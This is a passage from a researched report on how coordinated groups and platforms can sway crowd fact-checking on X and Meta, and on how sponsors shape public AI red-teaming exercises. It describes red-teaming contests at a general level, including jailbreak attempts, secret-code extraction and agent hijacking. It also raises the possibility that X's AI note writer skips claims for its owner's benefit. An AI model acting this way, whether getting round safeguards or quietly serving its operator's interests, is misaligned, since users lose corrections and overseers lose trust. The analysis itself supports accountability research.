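Half is a high proportion, but many notes disappear without any known campaign against them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2 per cent) later lost their status. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified users or people with many followers. Hinkle's posts would therefore have lost more notes than average even if he had never mentioned the notes.

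Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. When notes appeared, ratings jumped by 17 per cent for those that stayed up and by 90 per cent for those that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but people who usually disagreed with the note's writer became more hostile, while those whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more supportive. The opponents supplied only 7.9 per cent of the ratings in that period. When the researchers reran the scoring without them, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

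Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear less because of their quality than because of polarised or strategic rating. They are probably right that opponents' ratings decided the outcome in many cases. However, the formula scores a note on agreement between its critics and supporters, so removing the critics is almost certain to raise the score, and the rerun does not show that they were wrong. Selvam and colleagues give a more favourable account of the same process, in which more contributors see a weak note once it is displayed and vote it down, and some of the 13,202 notes must have deserved to be voted down.

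The data also can't separate organised campaigns from ordinary partisanship, as Chuai and colleagues acknowledge. A thousand negative ratings look much the same whether the raters each disliked the note or someone asked them to rate it down. The 30 per cent is therefore best used as a baseline for judging particular cases, not as an estimate of manipulation.

### Simulating a coordinated minority

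Truong and colleagues used simulated data because nobody knows the real intentions of X's raters. They generated 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, imitating the pattern of X's data from June 2025, and ran X's published code on them. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the helpful notes that the code failed to publish.

They then turned some raters into saboteurs, who rated honestly except when a note that deserved publication came from the camp they opposed. They rated those notes as if they were bad. When about 5 per cent of raters were saboteurs, the targeted camp began to lose more good notes than the other. At about 20 per cent, it lost all of them, while the other camp's notes were unaffected. Fewer saboteurs were needed if honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one camp's notes. Depending on these conditions, it took between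 5 and 19 per cent of raters to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes.

X's code includes a filter that should catch saboteurs by discarding raters who match the final verdict on fewer than two-thirds of the notes they rate. This works while saboteurs are rare, but enough of them can change the verdicts, which makes their ratings look accurate. Labelling companies that reward workers for agreeing with the majority have the same weakness.

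Saboteurs may not need to organise 5 per cent of all X's raters, which would be more than 57,000 of the roughly 1.15 million people in X's data who had rated at least one note. The simulated saboteurs were scattered at random across all the notes, but real ones can choose where to vote, so their share of the ratings on the notes they target matters more. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 5 per cent of that is about five people, the size of the group in the British case.

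Five people cannot remove just any note. The displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed had 183 ratings on average, and five votes would be less than 3 per cent of that. A group that small would need a note with few ratings, a note scoring just above the threshold, or help from partisans who were already going to vote the same way.

The simulation covers X's core formula and one filter, but none of X's other defences against groups that vote together. It also assumes that saboteurs can recognise a good note and that a single number captures each rater's bias. Some of its results look too pessimistic. When the simulated notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those published were unhelpful even though every rater was honest, whereas studies of real published notes have generally found them accurate. The range of 5 to 20 per cent therefore applies to the core formula with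 one filter, and X's complete system is probably harder to manipulate.

Targeted suppression would show up in publication rates. In the simulation, the share of the targeted camp's notes that were published fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Someone monitoring each camp's rate might notice this, but would first need a reliable way to tell which camp a note belonged to. The software's own estimates of notes' viewpoints were often inaccurate.

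### X's safeguards

Coordinated groups can also try to get bad notes displayed. Selvam and colleagues found that a small group could make the core formula detect agreement between camps where there was none, which was enough to lift some weaker notes over the display threshold. They did not test the whole system, so they have not shown that such a group would succeed on X today. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes and a fifth was once an intern on the team, so they have an interest in showing that X has dealt with the problem, but they also published a weakness in their own product.

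They list several safeguards that operate on top of the formula. One is a check for accounts whose ratings match more often than chance would explain. X can discard those ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change a lot. The recalculation resembles the test suggested above for Arena, which leaves out one cluster of accounts at a time. Repeated coordination makes a group easier to spot, but a group that acts only once may leave too little evidence. The check could also raise false alarms, because people with the same politics who follow the same accounts may well rate the same notes in the same way.

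Another safeguard recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. A note that then scores too low needs more ratings before X will display it. This limits the influence of about a thousand people, some of whom are probably the programme's most conscientious volunteers. It would do less against accounts used only for a short campaign.

X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. Without this rule, a note backed by one side could pass with the support of only one or two unusual raters from the other. But four is few enough that a large group might be able to supply them.

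The newest safeguard, which X introduced as a result of the study, checks a note's score against ratings that X requested. X notifies some contributors to ask them to rate particular notes, and offers others a feed of notes that need help. It calculates a second score from these ratings alone, and does not display the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. A group can still send its members to a note, but it can't easily arrange for X to ask them, so most of its ratings would be missing from the second score. This provides some of the benefit of random assignment while still letting contributors rate any note they like.

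Most of these rules protect against displaying a bad note. They do much less to stop people from hiding a good one, as in the British case, and each extra condition that a note must meet gives those people another way to block it. The search for accounts that vote together is an exception, because it can discard hostile ratings as well as friendly ones. The lock after two weeks also helps, since nobody can vote a note down after that. X could also use solicited ratings to protect good notes as well as to block bad ones. If a note received a sudden wave of negative votes from people X had not asked to rate it, but the people it had asked still found the note helpful, the software could keep the note on display while it investigated the votes.

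### What strict agreement hides

Requiring agreement between camps can keep good notes from being published even when nobody cheats. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 American election that had the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. The posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. The sample is small and the verdicts are the researchers' own, but lack of attention doesn't explain why these notes went unpublished, since they had more votes than any others.

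Truong and colleagues' simulation helps explain why. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the software missed only 1.3 per cent of the good ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed about 40 per cent or more in most conditions, even though every rater was honest. Part of the problem is therefore too few ratings, which more raters could fix. The rest comes from polarisation and differences in how lenient raters are, which extra volunteers would not necessarily help with.

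The results from the latest election are also poor. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1 per cent of the false claims it examined on X about the November 2026 midterms. This figure doesn't show how many notes the agreement rule blocked, because some posts may never have had a proposed note and others may have been waiting for ratings. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar mixture among 50 widely seen false posts after two hurricanes in 2024. Only five had a visible note, and about half of the other 45 had a proposed note that had not received enough support.

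Hiding good notes may also weaken the programme over time, because people whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63 per cent of writers who joined in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44 per cent of those who joined in late 2024. If raters become discouraged too, each organised group will make up a larger share of those who remain, just as it makes up a larger share of voters when turnout is low.

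X has good reasons not to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would let through more accurate notes on divisive subjects, but also more notes that only one side believes, and people on the other side might then stop trusting any notes. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that Community Notes is widely trusted partly because it so rarely addresses the most controversial claims, which is plausible but untested. If they are right, a programme that corrected more of those claims would lose some of the trust that makes its corrections persuasive.

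Since late 2025, X has also tried a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the original formula has assessed them, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The study proposes publishing stuck notes when the evidence in their favour is as strong as the evidence X's software has accepted before, with a margin of safety against opposition. Either method could get accurate notes to readers sooner. But a small group makes up a larger share of 30 ratings than of 200, so X would have to be quicker to detect accounts that vote together.

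Steve Nowottny, editor of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition can hide useful notes "whether coordinated or not", and called such systems "a fragile safeguard at best". Readers miss the correction either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because X can discard the ratings of five accounts that work together but not those of everyone who rates along party lines.

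### Can outsiders check Meta's version?

Outsiders could investigate all this because X publishes the programme's code and data, including individual ratings after a 48-hour delay. Publishing it also helps people who want to manipulate the system, since they can study how it works. Selvam and colleagues accept that risk for the sake of transparency, which is reasonable because the same openness let researchers find the weaknesses and propose repairs.

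Meta started a similar programme, built with X's published algorithm, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in 2025. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, bringing in new accounts is slow. Contributors must be over 18, with an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Their ratings count only after they have rated ten notes. Meta also admits people from its waiting list gradually and at random, so an organiser can't be sure of getting a whole group in by a given date. As on X, a published note can disappear during its first two weeks, after which its status locks.

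Outsiders cannot judge whether these rules work. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its decisions on content, that it had not detected any coordinated manipulation of the programme. The Board had received only some overall figures, in confidence. In its March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board said it was unclear whether Meta's safeguards were adequate for the scale of the threat. It was particularly concerned that AI agents would make it easier to create and run large numbers of accounts. It advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that the safeguards worked.

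Meta had told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including the full text of notes and each note's ratings and status history. Meta's formal reply, *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, promised more details about how the programme works but did not announce a data release. In September Meta was still working on how best to share the data.

By the midterm elections in November, Meta was publishing only a page with links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected the data feed behind that page every day for a month and obtained 6,519 published notes, about a quarter of them on American politics. This was probably most of the notes published in that time, since Meta told him that it published an average of 240 a day.

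That is enough to study what Meta's published notes are about, but not to look for manipulation. The feed leaves out proposed notes that Meta never displayed, and Meta does not release the ratings. If five accounts had voted down nearly every note on one party's Facebook posts before the midterms, only Meta could have found out. The lack of data could also matter outside the United States, because Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to replace professional fact-checkers with the system once it is confident it works.

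## X's own AI writers in Community Notes

Data on X's Community Notes is public, but until autumn 2026 outsiders could not tell that X itself was running the programme's most productive writers. These writers are AI programs that find doubtful posts, look for evidence and propose corrections. The possible organised interest here is X, which hosts the crowd and writes its rules, rather than a group of outsiders like the five accounts in the British election.

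### How an AI program becomes a note writer

According to Quartz, X announced in July 2025 that developers could submit AI programs, which would write practice notes before joining Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, which Li (2025) published on 30 June with X staff and other academics, had proposed a matching design in which AI would help write notes but only people would rate them. The first AI writer joined on 2 September. *World's First AI Community Note*, by Young, an independent developer, describes an early program that took posts on which enough contributors had requested a note and sent them to Perplexity, an AI research service.

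Programs connect through the AI Note Writer API, a public interface for fetching posts, testing drafts, submitting or deleting notes and following their ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help to run the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A newcomer needs an account with a verified phone number and email address, and must first submit 50 notes that contributors do not rate. X's software checks that at least 95 per cent of these have working links and at least 98 per cent are free of abuse. It also estimates whether enough of them address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes. Only five of the other 33 failed the opinion check. The rest either stopped before reaching 50 notes or passed but never published.

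A new writer may submit 10 notes a day. After its first 20 notes, its limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. A hit rate of 5 per cent allows 15 notes a day, 10 per cent allows 50, 15 per cent allows 200, and 20 per cent or more allows 500. If contributors reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. This scale protects raters from having to assess many poor notes, but it also concentrates the work among the writers with the highest hit rates. A writer with a 20 per cent hit rate can submit ten times as many notes as one with a 10 per cent hit rate, and so get about twenty times as many displayed.

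### Who wrote half of the displayed notes

AI accounts' share of displayed notes rose quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes displayed each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes and 13.9 per cent of displayed notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

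Observers misjudged who was behind the AI writers. Indicator attributed them to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The R Street Institute, an American think tank, acknowledged that it could not identify the operators, but still wrote that the most productive AI writers belonged to small operators, often individuals. It used this claim to argue that federal law should override state rules on AI.

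Around the start of October, Miller and colleagues' paper and its code revealed that X ran the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that six accounts using it had produced more than 90 per cent of AI-written notes in September, and 55 per cent of all notes rated helpful. Miller and colleagues' figure of 52 per cent for 2 to 29 June is consistent with the 55 per cent. R Street's figure is much lower because it averages over the launch period. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026.

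X's 52 per cent share leaves out Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. X's chatbot, Grok, drafts these notes, and contributors rate the drafts and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts by 5 May. Collaborative Notes reached the public less often than other notes, largely because few people rated them, so including them would probably raise X's share only slightly.

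Community Notes depended on a small number of writers even before it had AI writers. In 2024 the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator. But 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote notes each month, so that 1 per cent was at least 300 people, not all of whom worked for X.

### The advantages of being the host

DiResta argues that X's advantage is scale and access, and that its accounts aren't necessarily better at writing notes. About 9 per cent of their notes earn a "helpful" rating, counting those they delete. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

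By X's own figures, its Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June, submitted about 40,000 and had some 3,600 rated helpful, or one for every 66 drafts. This understates the work, because the program can generate up to six candidates for a post and the figures count them as one draft. Few volunteers could do that much work. The submissions averaged about 1,400 a day, nearly three times the most that one account may submit, so an operator can exceed the quota by running several accounts. Other developers may also run more than one, though each account has to earn its own quota.

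Information can also be hard or expensive for AI writers to get. DiResta built an AI writer for claims about American elections and found that many official websites block automated visitors. Election officials often use X to answer rumours, but DiResta would have to pay for X's data or for Grok to let the program read those answers. Otherwise, the program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats them.

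Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and must meet the same admission checks and quotas. This is a fair answer about the rules for submitting notes, but it doesn't address the cost of researching them. X also forbids others from training a foundation or frontier model on its content, while one of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data.

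Posting a note early also helps, because later notes collect fewer ratings and the scoring formula marks down notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings. Yet X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. Li and Bakker found no sign of the gap in display rates when the AI and human notes were written at about the same time.

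X's accounts are seldom late to propose notes. Excluding deleted notes, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time on posts where somebody else also proposed one. It was ahead of all other AI writers 95 per cent of the time. One reason is that it qualifies for the largest of the four feeds from which AI writers take posts.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Record a writer needs |
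|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | None |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, no more than 10% rejected |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | As for Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | As for Large, plus at least 100 more helpful than rejected notes in 90 days |

Any writer can qualify for the XXL feed, but the rule favours writers who already have a strong record. A newcomer typically sees a post some seven hours later than the Community Writer could have, and must build a record from notes that arrive late. The small feed partly makes up for this because it contains the posts that users most want corrected. Writers who qualify for the XXL feed also get live ratings. The Community Writer checks these every minute and can delete a note after three or four ratings if it looks likely to fail.

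### What X says in its defence

X mainly argues that human raters still decide which notes appear. Raters do reject AI notes. CJR found AI notes that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president, and raters kept them from the public.

Raters also seem to like many of the AI notes. R Street found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8 per cent of the AI notes helpful, against 68.5 per cent of the human notes. The second comparison is less reliable, because it leaves out the many notes that never reach a verdict and favours writers that delete failing notes early. AI notes also used volunteers' time more efficiently, receiving 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human notes. The AI writers' main weakness was choosing posts that needed no correction,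 which raters gave as a reason in about half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes.

X also argues that its AI writer adds to what people do. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42 per cent of posts with a displayed note had only AI-proposed notes, and 30 per cent had none from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI notes, found them helpful and decided not to write their own.

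That may be true of some posts. On others, nobody else may have noticed the false claim, or a person might have written a note an hour later if the program hadn't written one first. R Street's data partly support X, since people still wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. However, those data end in March, before AI accounts wrote half of the displayed notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined after X introduced Grok. Their paper is about people asking a chatbot instead of the crowd, but an automatic note writer could discourage volunteers in the same way.

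X has open-sourced the Community Writer, so anyone can read its prompts and run a copy. This makes it much easier to scrutinise than the instructions that labelling companies give their workers. According to the paper, the release includes prompts and training code for the smaller models, but not the specially trained versions of Grok.

### Proposing notes and approving them

Whether X has regained control depends on the kind of control. X's six accounts have a great deal of agenda power, which is influence over what a body gets to decide on. They choose posts, word the corrections and usually reach posts before other AI writers. Volunteers hold approval power, the ability to decide what passes, although X writes the software that counts their ratings.

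Agenda power is weaker here than on many committees, where a chair can keep a subject off the agenda. Any human contributor can write a note on any post, and writers other than the six accounts produced 45 per cent of the notes rated helpful in September. X has more control over the wording in Collaborative Notes, because its software selects which of the contributors' suggestions to adopt. De and colleagues found that the software was most likely to accept factual corrections and added context, and rarely accepted subjective judgements about policy.

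A proposed note can also have effects without being approved. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note wrongly claiming that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Only some X users could see the note, and raters never approved it, but CJR reports that screenshots spread and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

DiResta concludes that X has reclaimed much of the power it handed to users. This is right about the power to propose notes, but the evidence does not show capture. The six accounts are coordinated, since X runs them all, and their large share has lasted since at least June. But raters can still refuse X's notes, and nobody has published evidence that X selects or words them for its own benefit. X's position is better described as a conflict of interest, because the company competes under quotas and feeds that it designs. X made that conflict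 harder to see by not identifying its accounts earlier, since raters could tell that AI had written a note but not that X had.

According to an AFP report that eNCA published, the false midterm claims without a note included some that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted. A case from June suggests that such notes are missing because of the raters, not because X's AI writers favour Musk. A false claim spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes, and Musk amplified allegations of rigging. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors proposed about fifty notes and none appeared. There was no shortage of proposals, so even a perfectly impartial AI writer might have made no difference.

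The balance would change if AI also rated notes. R Street recommends this to relieve overworked volunteers, with AI ratings clearly labelled and given less weight than people's. That might work if independent groups ran the AI raters, but if X ran them, the company would have partial control over both writing and rating notes, and could no longer answer its critics by pointing to the human vote.

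### The posts that X's writers skip

Bias by omission would be the hardest kind to detect, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. The Community Writer can drop a post at several stages. One model estimates which posts will end up with a helpful note, using their content, popularity and facts about the author such as follower count and verification. In June it passed only 17 per cent of posts in the XXL feed. The writing models can then decline to draft a note, and other models reject most of the drafts.

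A bias could develop without anyone at X intending it. Since the program learns from past approvals, it may learn to avoid subjects on which the two camps never agree, however false the claim. The quotas also push outside developers away from these subjects, because a writer that concentrates on divisive election rumours will have a low hit rate and therefore a small allowance. The XXL feed contained 73 per cent of the posts on which people had written a successful note, and only 56 per cent remained after the filter.

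X's public data include the notes that its accounts submitted, but not the posts they passed over. To judge whether X chooses posts to serve its own interests, outsiders would need a record of every post the program considered, including its author, its subject and the stage at which the program dropped it. Independent fact-checkers could then review a random sample of the skipped posts without knowing who wrote them. It would be serious evidence of self-interest if the program skipped false claims that favoured Musk or his companies much more often than equally popular and divisive ones that hurt them. If it skipped both at similar rates, the suspicion would be much weaker.

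Such a record is practical to publish. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* shows the daily work of an AI writer linked to the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, including where posts drop out.

X could test its claim that its writer adds to human work by keeping the writer away from a random tenth of eligible posts and counting how many received a helpful note from somebody else. If hardly any did, that would support X's claim. If most did, X's accounts would largely be replacing other writers. X has already used this kind of randomisation, when it let its second writing model submit an additional note on a random 10 per cent of posts.

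## Public red-teaming of AI models

Omissions are also hard to detect in public red-teaming, where outsiders test AI models for faults. The reports show what the testers found, but not what they missed, ignored or were not allowed to look for.

Developers do much of their red-teaming in private. In a public exercise, an organiser recruits outsiders, gives them access to one or more models and a list of harms to look for, and appoints judges to decide which findings count. Someone also has to fund the exercise, and someone has to decide what to publish. An organised interest that controlled even one of these steps could make a model look safer, or more dangerous, than it is.

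### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran it with two other groups, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. AI Village (2023) announced that the White House's science office was supporting the event. Eight developers provided models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Scale AI, the labelling company, built the testing platform, and NVIDIA, which also provided a model, donated the prizes.

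According to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, a committee "with representatives from all stakeholders" designed the challenges, so the developers presumably had a say in them. Each tester had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 challenges, such as getting a model to describe a law that doesn't exist. Testers who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

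*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the data, counts 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42 per cent. (The summary gives 45.39 per cent, which doesn't match its own totals.)

The publication rules protected the developers. The organisers removed obvious signs of which model had given each answer. Outside researchers could get the data that September only if they agreed to withhold their papers until February 2024, let the stakeholders review them a month earlier, and then delete the data. Everyone else had to wait a year. The organisers' own report had co-authors from Cohere and Google, which had both entered models, and all the partners received it in advance for review. Its summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes the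 analysis as independent.

No public evidence shows that a company used its right of review to change a conclusion. There was a fair argument for hiding the names. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra protections, so a ranking would have been misleading. But without names, the public could not learn whose model had failed most often.

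### Choosing the models and the harms

A developer could influence a red-teaming exercise by supplying a model with stronger safeguards than the one ordinary users get. Meta did something comparable on Chatbot Arena when it entered a specially tuned model, but nobody has documented a developer doing this in public red-teaming.

Testers would struggle to notice such a switch. In November 2024 Singapore's media and technology agency, IMDA, and Humane Intelligence brought together teams from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. The testers' guide listed a small version of Meta's Llama, but the teams tested one about 70 times larger. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* discloses this in a footnote, and nothing suggests the switch was more than a late change.

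Narrow scope is well documented, particularly in bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report faults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI faults. The bounty programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each covered only vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could lead to an incident, in that company's own systems. Google described four kinds of attack on its models, but its programme accepted only three, and it sent reports of harmful content elsewhere.

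Companies have a legitimate reason for such limits, since the engineers who fix data leaks may not be the right people to judge an offensive answer. But the limits also determine which faults people are paid to find, much as a client's instructions determine what labellers look for.

A state could try to influence the scope of a red-teaming event through the people it sends. Before the Singapore event, the delegations voted on the kinds of bias that most concerned their countries, and the organisers drew on the votes to set five categories. China's delegation put national identity first, by which it mostly meant Western stereotypes of Chinese people, and gave religion a low priority. Religious bias then came up less often in the Chinese tests. A government that wanted to avoid attention to its treatment of religious minorities would welcome that result, but there is no evidence that any government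 told its delegation how to vote. The vote also had limited effect because the organisers included religion in a category that every team tested.

Testers may not cover harms evenly, even when the list of harms is open. In 2,350 conversations at DEF CON, testers tried to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Only 191 conversations dealt with "overcorrection", in which a model treats similar questions inconsistently while trying to be fair to a minority. An organiser who wanted few findings on a subject could list it but make it dull, difficult or worth few points. This is only a possibility, but such manipulation would be hard to distinguish from clumsy design.

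### Choosing the testers

Anyone at DEF CON could take part as often as they liked. Singapore needed testers who knew the local language and culture, so it relied on a partner institute in each country to help find them. Some of these institutes had a stake in the results. South Korea's partner was NAVER, a technology company that develops its own AI models. Singapore's partner was AI Singapore, which had made one of the four models under test.

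The arrangement was similar at the second Singapore challenge, in January 2026, which looked for leaks of confidential data. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), it was invitation-only, and institutes in 14 countries each had to nominate five testers. AI Singapore was again one of these institutes, and the test applications ran on two models, one of which was its own. In both years the organisers hid the models' identities from the testers, which makes favouritism harder, although people who work on a model might recognise its style. The conflict of interest is documented, but no evidence has emerged that an institute picked testers who would go easy on a model or hard on a rival.

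An American exercise in autumn 2024 used a qualifying round instead of nominations. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enter. Some of its authors worked for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercise. The 457 people who enrolled tested three models online, and the organisers chose the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting by score would make it harder for an organiser to favour friends, because the scores show why people qualified. But the online round rewarded skill at tasks such as making a film guide reveal spoilers, and the people who do that well may not be the best at spotting bad medical advice.

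Open entry has the opposite weakness. A campaign group could send a hundred members to report the same kind of fault, which would make a model look unusually prone to that fault and use up the judges' time. There is no public evidence that any group has tried this.

Judges would have little capacity to grade so many submissions. IMDA called grading the most difficult part of its first challenge, and some graders found it hard to finish in time.

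Counting distinct faults instead of reports would weaken such a campaign, and Singapore's bonus points for variety also discouraged repetition. Demanding more from each report helps too. At DEF CON in 2024, testers had to write up each fault properly, and 495 people produced only 200 reports, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). Online contests can be much larger. In spring 2025, a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan with Britain's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). A few hundred coordinated reports would be a tiny share of that total, but they could still dominate a rarely tested subject.

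### Judging the findings

At the first Singapore challenge, judges had a stake in the results. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes delegations of five testers and one annotator, who graded findings. Accepted findings earned points, and the best national teams won prizes, so the annotators were grading their own teammates' work.

They graded the tests in regional languages and accepted 67.2 per cent of the 1,380 responses that testers had flagged. IMDA's staff graded the English tests and accepted 49.2 per cent of the 829 flagged there. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' fluency and other factors also contributed.

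Another possible explanation is that graders favoured their own delegations, but the prize list offers little support for it. China and India came first and second, and their languages, Mandarin and Hindi, were the two in which IMDA did not find the models clearly worse than in English. Workload may also have mattered, since nine national annotators had about 153 responses each, while IMDA lists 23 staff annotators for the English responses. IMDA could help separate these explanations by asking people from outside the delegations to regrade a sample without seeing the first verdicts.

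Contest rules can also give the sponsor control over the judges. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, two of three judges had to approve a finding, but GSMA reserved the right to replace judges and change the criteria at any time without notice. Such a clause could let a sponsor reject an unwelcome finding without breaking the rules, though it may only be legal caution, and there is no sign that GSMA used it this way.

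The second Singapore challenge needed much less judgement. The organisers hid a secret code in each of seven test applications, and testers scored by extracting and submitting it. The codes differed between testers, so they could not share answers. Because the organisers knew what there was to find, they could also see what testers missed. Only six of the more than 80 testers solved all seven challenges in both English and their regional language. But this method works only for faults that organisers can plant and a computer can check, which excludes most questions of bias or bad advice.

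### Withholding the results

The clearest documented case of a withheld report comes from the American exercise, which was part of a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency. The in-person round took place in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where testers examined four systems, including Llama. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

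The full report never appeared. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Unnamed people told the magazine WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the new administration. NIST declined to comment. A former employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too, so ordinary official caution may be part of the explanation. It is well established that the report was withheld, but not why. In October 2025 Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor of the in-person round only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

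The new administration also set out to change what testers look for in such exercises. The testers in Arlington had used NIST's list of AI risks. In July 2025 the government's AI plan called for more red-teaming, but it also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its risk framework. An elected government is entitled to set priorities, but if later exercises are based on the revised framework, testers may report fewer problems on those subjects even if the models have not improved.

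Developers sometimes help publish red-teaming results that reflect badly on them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI, a centre within NIST, wrote with Gray Swan, the British institute and several leading AI developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models.

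A sponsor's right to review a draft is reasonable if it has a deadline and covers only factual errors and details that would help attackers. It becomes a means of control if the sponsor can delay publication indefinitely. DEF CON's terms at least had fixed dates.

### Testing without an invitation

Independent testers can look for what an official exercise left out, but they usually need an account with the developer, whose terms of use may forbid the tests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop developers from closing those researchers' accounts. The most important condition was that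 a company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time.

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. The organisers of the DEF CON challenge accepted that closed testing is sometimes necessary to safeguard security and intellectual property. Someone checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack may send it the same messages as an attacker, so a blanket promise not to close accounts could protect attackers. An independent body could register testers in advance, but whoever controlled the register could keep critics out.

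Progress since 2024 has been uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have channels for outside reports, and Anthropic's accepts anonymous ones. But only 3 of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared in 2026 accepted anonymous reports, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when a fault probably affects several companies' models. They also wrote that legal protection for good-faith testers "remain[s] essential".

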